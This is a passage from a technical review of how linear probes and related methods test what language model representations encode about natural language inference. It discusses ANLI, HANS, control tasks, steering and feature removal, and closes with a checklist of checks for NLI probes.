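RoBERTa's score drops more between SNLI and ANLI than that of either kind of probe, even though RoBERTa reads both texts together and doesn't have to fit the premise into one vector. Some of this drop occurs because ANLI's examples were selected partly for fooling RoBERTa. But XLNet, which wasn't used to select examples, drops almost as far, from 0.88 to 0.33. ANLI's examples are therefore hard enough to produce the whole gap even without the one-vector limit.

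Qwen2.5 loses much less than RoBERTa, but it also differs in size, training data and architecture, and it reasons in words before answering. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters adds 12 points on ANLI and 8 on SNLI, which suggests that size is part of the explanation.

The one-vector limit could still be a cause of the probes' low scores, but no one has published a test of the same model with the two texts together and apart, which would measure the limit's effect. It also isn't clear that the decoders Nikolaev and Padó probed could answer ANLI's questions when given both texts. Madaan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lucas Weber and colleagues that found low scores on ANLI, MNLI and HANS for prompted Llama 1 models, the original versions of the Llama models that Nikolaev and Padó probed. If a model can't find the answer when it reads both texts, a probe's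 failure to find it in two separate vectors is weak evidence about what the vectors contain.

### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

The best probe scores on ANLI came from decoders, but those decoders were also much larger than the encoders. Weller and colleagues' Ettin suite removes that confound by pairing encoders with decoders of the same size, from 17 million to a billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens.

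On MNLI, the encoders are clearly better. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scores 91.3% and the decoder 88.2%. Even the encoder with 150 million parameters scores 89.2%, a point more than the larger decoder.

Weller and colleagues also tried to turn the finished decoders into encoders by training them to predict hidden words for another 50 billion tokens, but the models' MNLI scores stayed about the same. Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that training on next-word prediction first and hidden-word prediction second worked better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the other study's much smaller training runs, of 100 billion tokens.

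These results make it unlikely that decoders are better at NLI in general. With the cosine probe, the best decoder beat the best encoder on MNLI by 4 points, but encoders do better than decoders among the Ettin models, where size and training data are equal. The obvious explanation for the decoders' lead in Nikolaev and Padó's comparison is that they were larger.

It isn't the only one, though. When an encoder reads both texts, the hypothesis can influence its vectors for the premise, and separate encoding removes this advantage. The Ettin comparison also involves fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and covers only MNLI. Running Nikolaev and Padó's probes on the Ettin pairs, with the same pooling rule for both, would show which architecture produces better sentence vectors. This would be fairly easy to run, since the models are public and small.

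### What a single vector leaves out

Because a decoder reads from left to right, it can answer correctly when given both texts and still produce sentence vectors from which a probe can't recover the answer.

Suppose a decoder reads the passage about the bridge that opened in 1932, followed by the hypothesis "The bridge opened before 1940". Because later words can't affect the vectors of earlier ones, the passage's vectors are the same as they would be without the hypothesis, as long as the text before the passage is the same. Any fact the model takes from the passage when it reads the hypothesis must already be in those vectors.

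A model that reads both sentences together has access to more of the passage. When it reaches "1940", it can use the vector for "1932" directly, in every layer. A probe on separate encodings gets only the vector for the passage's last token. For a passage of 70 tokens, OPT 30B computes about 500,000 numbers at each layer, and the probe gets 7,168 of them. The year may be almost impossible to read from the last token's vector even if it is easy to read from the vector for the year itself.

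Boufouss and colleagues' lists of facts are a comparable bottleneck. The researchers tried to make up for the loss on ANLI by adding about 600,000 training pairs from MNLI and FEVER, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points on average. More training pairs can't restore a detail that is missing from the input. A single vector, by contrast, may still contain the detail in a form that a linear probe can't use.

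A three-way test on one frozen decoder could separate these possibilities:

1. Encode the texts separately and give a classifier one vector for each.
2. Encode them separately, but keep all the passage's token vectors and let the classifier use the hypothesis's vector to choose among them.
3. Encode them together and give a linear classifier the vector of the last token.

If accuracy on ANLI rises much more than on SNLI between the first and second set-ups, pooling is hiding details that the model had encoded. If it rises only in the third, the details are of little use until the model's own layers compare the two texts. If it stays low in all three, the model probably can't solve these examples, and the one-vector limit isn't the main problem. The second set-up needs a larger classifier than the first, and that classifier might learn part of the comparison itself, so the second set-up would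 need a control with randomly assigned labels.

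## What can a probe score show about meaning in a representation?

A model can get most examples of a certain kind wrong even when its vectors contain the information needed to get them right. A probe can also predict labels almost perfectly from a model's vectors for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

### Low scores from a misplaced boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, where every hypothesis repeats words from its premise. BERT scored 32.4% on the half of HANS where word overlap gives the wrong answer. They then froze BERT's weights and replaced its classifier with a new linear one fitted to HANS's labels, which separated entailment from non-entailment with 95.6% accuracy. They did the same with numerical items whose premises come from maths problems.

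| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | Original classifier | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, overlap gives the wrong answer | 32.4% | not reported separately |
| HANS, overlap gives the right answer | 97.7% | not reported separately |
| HANS, all examples | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| Numerical items | 42.6% | 97.4% |
| MNLI | about 84% | 82.4% |

The fair baseline is BERT's 65.0% on all of HANS, and 95.6% is still an improvement of about 31 points over that. On MNLI, where the original classifier already worked well, a new one did no better.

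Suppose BERT reduces each sentence pair to one number, and its classifier labels a pair "entailment" whenever that number is above 0. MNLI's entailments lie around 5 and its other pairs around −5. If HANS's entailments lie around 8 and its non-entailments around 4, the classifier labels them all entailments, although a boundary at 6 would separate them.

Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that low accuracy on such tests doesn't mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In their view, the encoder learns something general about inference from MNLI, but the classifier's boundary suits only MNLI. Two of their training runs scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, yet new classifiers reached 95.5% and 95.0%, so the difference between the runs lay mostly in the boundary. Refitting the classifier doesn't always work. When they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases and tested it on PAWS, a set of misleading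 pairs with high word overlap, a new classifier reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% with randomly shuffled labels.

HANS is a weak test of whether the encoder learned something general, because its 30,000 examples come from only 30 templates. BERT's vectors here have 768 numbers, and in that many dimensions a linear boundary can divide 30 points into almost any two groups. If BERT's vectors cluster by template, the new classifier only has to learn which templates go with which label. Some templates also contain words that reveal the label. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" doesn't entail that the actor slept, while "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" does. HANS is meant to test the inference that "if" leaves open whether the actor slept, but the new classifier could have learned this from HANS's labels. The numerical items may have a similar weakness, since their hypotheses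 were also generated from a pattern.

Delbari and Pilehvar compared their result with that of a classifier fitted to shuffled labels, which scored 56.2% on HANS. But shuffling breaks the link between template and label, so this comparison can't show whether the real classifier relied on templates. Giving each template a random label would be a better control. If a linear classifier also scored around 95% on those labels, the original result would be evidence about templates, not entailment. Fitting the classifier on some templates and testing it on others would be better still.

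The 56.2% is also slightly suspicious, because a classifier should score 50% on shuffled labels for examples it wasn't fitted on. A linear classifier with 768 weights can fit about 56% of 30,000 random labels, so Delbari and Pilehvar probably scored this baseline on the examples they used for fitting. If they scored the real labels the same way, 95.6% is a little too high, but the effect is far too small to explain the result.

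### Would a new boundary help on ANLI?

The same explanation is less plausible for ANLI, where it would mean that the frozen models' vectors contain the answers but the probes' boundary is in the wrong place. BERT's original classifier had never seen HANS, whereas Nikolaev and Padó fitted their probes to ANLI's own training pairs. Those probes therefore already had the advantage that Delbari and Pilehvar gave their new classifiers.

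The models also differ. Delbari and Pilehvar's BERT had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs and processed both texts together, so its vector for a pair could already contain the result of comparing them. Nikolaev and Padó's models had no NLI training and encoded each text separately. High separability in Delbari and Pilehvar's vectors is therefore weak evidence of how separable Nikolaev and Padó's are.

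A misplaced boundary could still lower ANLI scores. A boundary fitted to ANLI's training examples, most of which the adversary got right, may not suit its test examples, which differ from them. A second problem affects only the cosine probe, whose threshold is always 0. If the cosine were around 0.9 for entailed pairs and 0.6 for contradicted ones, a threshold of 0.75 would separate them, but the probe would call every pair an entailment. Researchers could check for this without new training by choosing the threshold on the development set. The triplet probe has no threshold, so a misplaced one can't explain its low scores on ANLI.

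The closest equivalent of Delbari and Pilehvar's test would be to fit a new probe on ANLI's development set and score it on the test set, since both contain only verified errors. The development set has about 2,100 entailments and contradictions, fewer than the 7,168 numbers in each OPT 30B vector. A linear classifier could therefore fit almost any labels, so the probe would have to be much smaller. If its test accuracy were still well above the published score, the choice of training examples would be a likely cause of the low scores.

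### What a probe can learn by itself

A high score may partly reflect the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the random-label check mentioned earlier, which they call a control task. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred.

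They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network memorised nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent grammar.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. Something similar could explain why probes of encoders' lower layers did well on SNLI's triplets, though nobody has run control tasks on those probes.

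Selectivity also depends on the representation, because a probe can learn random word labels more easily when the representation makes it easy to tell which word is present. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representations, which accounts for both the final accuracy and the effort of extracting the property.

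In Nikolaev and Padó's probes for OPT 30B, the smallest matrix has about 14,000 weights and the largest about 51 million, so a control would be especially useful for the larger probes. A control that gives random labels to individual words doesn't suit NLI, where each label belongs to a pair of texts, but researchers can design one around a suspected clue.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a shortcut in a problem other than NLI. Its probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can learn the effect of position but nothing more. All 50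 real probes in the main analysis beat this control.

For NLI, a researcher could shuffle the training labels among examples whose hypotheses contain a negation, and separately among those whose hypotheses don't. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that negation suggests contradiction. Any advantage of a probe trained on the original labels would have to come from something other than that association.

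### Untrained models

Another baseline uses a network of the same design with random weights. The researcher encodes the same texts with it and trains the same probe on the resulting vectors. If the probe does nearly as well, the original score is poor evidence that pretraining taught the model anything relevant.

Such baselines can be strong. *No Training Required* (2019) combined pretrained word vectors with random, untrained sentence encoders. These generally did better than simply pooling the word vectors, and trained encoders did only slightly better than the random ones. This is partly because a random transformation can turn a small vector into a much larger one, which gives the classifier more features to use. The baseline's vectors should therefore have as many dimensions as those of the model under test.

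Two randomised versions of Nikolaev and Padó's models would be useful. The first would randomise every weight, so the probe would have to learn all the relationships between words from the NLI data. The second would keep the pretrained token vectors and randomise only the layers above them, so the probe could also use what the model had learned about individual words. If the second version scored close to 0.93 on SNLI's triplets, knowledge of individual words would be enough to explain most of that result.

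### Information that a model doesn't need

A representation may encode a property from pretraining that plays no part in the task the model performs. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on a version of MNLI in which the main verb of every premise and hypothesis was in the past tense, so tense could not help the encoders predict the label. They then tested whether a probe could recover tense from the encoders' vectors for other sentences, and compared the results with those for encoders trained on an equally large sample of ordinary MNLI pairs.

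| Probe accuracy, for encoders that average their word states | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Training on pairs where the property was useless made almost no difference.

Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors and trained on all of MNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random word vectors, encoders trained on only past-tense pairs represented tense about as well as those trained on all of MNLI. In another experiment, networks trained on strings of letters retained whether a string contained the letter "c", although the researchers had inserted it at random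 and it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

These findings make it hard to infer how a model performs a task from what a probe can recover. They matter less for Nikolaev and Padó, who asked what information the vectors contain. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes can answer that question, however the information got there. But a high NLI probe score doesn't show that the model draws the inference, or that it would use the information if asked to.

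### Perfect scores for the wrong property

In one extreme case, a probe reached 100% accuracy without providing any evidence for the property it was supposed to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 problems of each of three kinds, with each kind drawn from a different dataset. Deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, inductive ones from the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation, from αNLI. A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 distinguished the three kinds without error.

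However, each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so a probe that identified the dataset would also identify the kind of reasoning correctly every time. The datasets differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI's problems have two answer options while those in the other datasets have four.

Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the model's vectors from the dataset, the number of options and response length. When they subtracted its predictions and trained new probes on what was left, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

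That control is weaker than it looks, because subtracting what the dataset predicts makes the average vector nearly the same for all three datasets, and therefore for all three kinds of reasoning. A linear probe would then have almost nothing to use, even if the model represented reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove real information, and suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

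They also tested whether the model used the difference between the groups. They shifted its internal vectors from one group's average towards another's while it worked on up to 15 problems that it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% across shifts in 20 random directions. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.286), but with so few problems the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study shows that the perfect score is not evidence of distinct reasoning types, though it doesn't rule out that the model has them.

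NLI probes avoid the worst of this problem because SNLI, MNLI and ANLI each contain all three labels, so recognising the dataset doesn't reveal the label. The closest equivalent is clues in the hypotheses, such as negation and length, which only partly coincide with the labels. Subtracting their effects would remove some real information but leave a good deal for a probe to detect.

### Changing one thing at a time

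A more direct way to test for meaning is to change one thing in a sentence and see what happens to the vectors. Aljaafari and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier. They made one of six changes to a hypothesis, and a classifier identified which one with 84.8% to 99% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Some of the classifier's accuracy could have come from recognising the new label, since three of the changes were meant to produce contradictions and three to produce neutral pairs. When the researchers compared only changes with the same intended label, average accuracy was 54% for contradictions and 66% for neutral pairs. Guessing would score 33%, so the vectors do differ between changes that lead to the same label, but much less clearly than a reader would infer from the main figures.

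Surface features could account for some of this too. Negating a sentence adds words such as "did not". The median negated hypothesis was two tokens longer than the original, while replacing a word with its opposite left the median length unchanged. For one part of Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier was most accurate (95.9%) on one of the first layers. It seems unlikely that a layer this early represents much of the sentence's meaning.

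Researchers can test whether the differences affect the model's answers by steering, which means changing the model's vectors and observing its output. Aljaafari and colleagues averaged the differences that each type of edit produced, then added the average to the vectors for unedited pairs. The table gives the share of cases where the model switched to the intended label, at the best layer and steering strength for each entry.

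| Change to the hypothesis | Intended label | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Contradiction | 96% | 6% | 56% |
| Opposite word | Contradiction | 78% | 100% | 20% |
| Different quantifier | Contradiction | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| More general word | Neutral | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| More specific word | Neutral | 46% | 96% | 4% |
| Another word from the same category | Neutral | 16% | 98% | 14% |

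The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, hardly ever switched its answer, even though the classifier was most accurate on its vectors. A classifier's accuracy in detecting a change evidently poorly predicts whether adding the same direction will affect the answer.

When steering works, it is better evidence than decoding because it changes the model's own prediction. But it doesn't show that the model now represents a different hypothesis, since the added direction might just make the model more likely to answer "contradiction". The researchers also had to add large vectors, and the effects shrank substantially with smaller ones.

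Some of the intended labels are also questionable. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the pairs and checked them against a list of requirements. In the researchers' example of replacing a word with a more general one, the premise is that a company hired three new engineers, and the hypothesis changes from "The company hired new engineers" to "The company hired new staff". The intended label is neutral, but engineers who have just joined a company are new staff, so the premise still entails the hypothesis. For pairs like this one, steering is counted as a success when it makes the steered model give the wrong answer.

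### Probing for the steps of an inference

Natural logic, a theory that derives entailments from word substitutions, explains why the staff example should be an entailment. Replacing a word with a more general one normally preserves truth, but under negation, replacing it with a more specific one does. For example, "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" entails "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

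Let *X* ⊑ *Y* mean that every *X* is a *Y*, as with raspberries and fruit. Let *f* be a context with a gap, and *f*(*X*) the sentence formed by putting *X* in that gap. The context is upward monotone if *X* ⊑ *Y* implies that *f*(*X*) entails *f*(*Y*), and downward monotone if *X* ⊑ *Y* implies that *f*(*Y*) entails *f*(*X*). The correct label therefore depends only on the relation between the words and the direction of the context, and a researcher can probe for each separately.

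Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, built the NLI-XY dataset for this purpose by putting pairs of words into contexts of both kinds. No context or word pair appears in both the training and test data, so a probe can't succeed by memorising them. They also ran control tasks with random labels for each word pair and each context. They tested models fine-tuned on MNLI, with and without extra training on HELP, a dataset designed to teach this kind of reasoning.

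| Model | Probe for the context's direction | Probe for the word relation | Model's own accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART-large, MNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |

Always guessing the same direction would score about 51%, so RoBERTa's vectors contained little usable information about direction before the extra training. A model can evidently do well on MNLI without representing a basic part of inference in a form that a linear probe can detect.

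RoBERTa's results suggest that HELP improved its reasoning by teaching it about context, as the researchers argue. BART's results are harder to explain this way, because its accuracy on NLI-XY rose by 19 points but the probe for context improved by only 3. BART may have already represented context well enough and learned to use it better.

### Removing a feature

If a model uses a feature, removing that feature from its vectors should make its answers worse. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried this on several NLI models. They trained a linear probe for the feature, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than always choosing the same answer. They then passed the altered vectors to the model's own NLI classifier.

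RoBERTa with HELP training scored about 79.8% on NLI-XY before any information was removed from its vectors. Removing either the word relation or the direction of the context changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and removing both raised it by 0.3. Such results are usually interpreted to mean that the model used neither feature, but the correct labels depend only on these two features. Removing the entailment label itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, to about 78%, even though linear probes could no longer recover the label from the vectors. In one other model, removing the label lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

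Rozanova and colleagues' explanation is that each removal affects only a few of the vector's many dimensions, and the rest contain much of the same information. That explanation is incomplete if the model's final classifier is linear, as they assume, because a linear classifier could not score 78% on vectors from which no linear probe can recover the label. The classifier may instead be a small multi-layer network, which Delbari and Pilehvar describe as the usual design. Such a network could use information that linear probes miss.

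The researchers then kept only the directions that the probes had selected, instead of removing them. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the word relation, for both features combined, or for the label. For the context's direction, it didn't rise much faster than with random directions. This test is more informative than removal, but it needs many random comparisons. As few as three random directions sometimes gave the model its full accuracy and sometimes gave far less, so with a single random baseline, the conclusion could depend on which directions were drawn.

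A failed removal is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its title that removing a single direction does not test whether a feature is necessary.

### Checks for an NLI probe

The following checks would make it safer to treat an NLI probe's score as evidence about meaning, and none of them requires training a language model.

| Check | What a good result rules out |
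|---|---|
| Train the probe on hypotheses alone | Clues in the hypotheses are enough to reach the full score |
| Shuffle the premises at test time | The trained probe ignores the premise |
| Use an untrained model | The probe could score as well without anything learned in pretraining |
| Test on a different dataset | The probe relies on patterns found in only one dataset |
| Report results by type of inference | A few easy types account for the average |
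| Report intervals, with the layer chosen in advance | The score is luck |

To run a distance probe on hypotheses alone, the researcher can replace the projected premise *Mp* with a fixed point *a*, learned during training, and count a triplet as correct when *Me* is nearer to *a* than *Mc* is. Neither this check nor shuffling the premises rules out word overlap as an explanation for the probe's score, so another baseline could use only the number of shared words and the length of each text.

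Transfer between datasets is the hardest check to interpret. A probe that transfers between SNLI and MNLI would be weak evidence that the representation encodes meaning, because workers wrote the hypotheses in both datasets under similar instructions and left some of the same clues to the label. Transfer from MNLI to ANLI would be stronger evidence, since a model trained only on the older datasets' hypotheses did no better than guessing on ANLI.

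For some properties, a probe trained on one dataset can transfer well to another. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe for the direction of cause and effect on 160 items from one dataset and applied it unchanged to two parts of another. The probe scored 84.4% and 91.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. A direction derived from science questions also worked on exam questions in related subjects, but not on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In two of the three models compared, the directions for the different tasks were almost at right angles.

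Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how much text a model had left to write. Probes trained on natural data beat a simple baseline on synthetic data in 10 of 18 cases, but probes trained on synthetic data did not beat it on natural data in any of 22 cases. This is another reason to be cautious about the linear boundary fitted to HANS. If the boundary reflects general knowledge of entailment, it should also separate MNLI's entailments from its other pairs.

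A probe may fail to transfer only because its decision boundary is in the wrong place, as happened with BERT's original classifier on HANS. Researchers should therefore report the probe's accuracy before and after refitting it on the new dataset. They could also use triplets, which need no threshold.

Results by type of inference matter on ANLI because average accuracy can hide large differences between types. About 40% of the entailments and contradictions in ANLI's development set involve numbers or dates. A probe that performed at chance on these pairs and scored 68% on the rest would average 61%, the same as the best cosine probe. Researchers could easily check for this using the existing expert tags, but because the tags cover only the development set, the probe's layer and size would need to be chosen on other data. Accuracy on the roughly 800 pairs involving numbers or dates would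 have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

Many ANLI hypotheses share a passage, and confidence intervals should account for this. Researchers can do so by resampling whole passages instead of individual pairs. To compare two probes, they should resample the same passages for both and calculate the difference in score each time, since the two probes are likely to make errors on many of the same passages.
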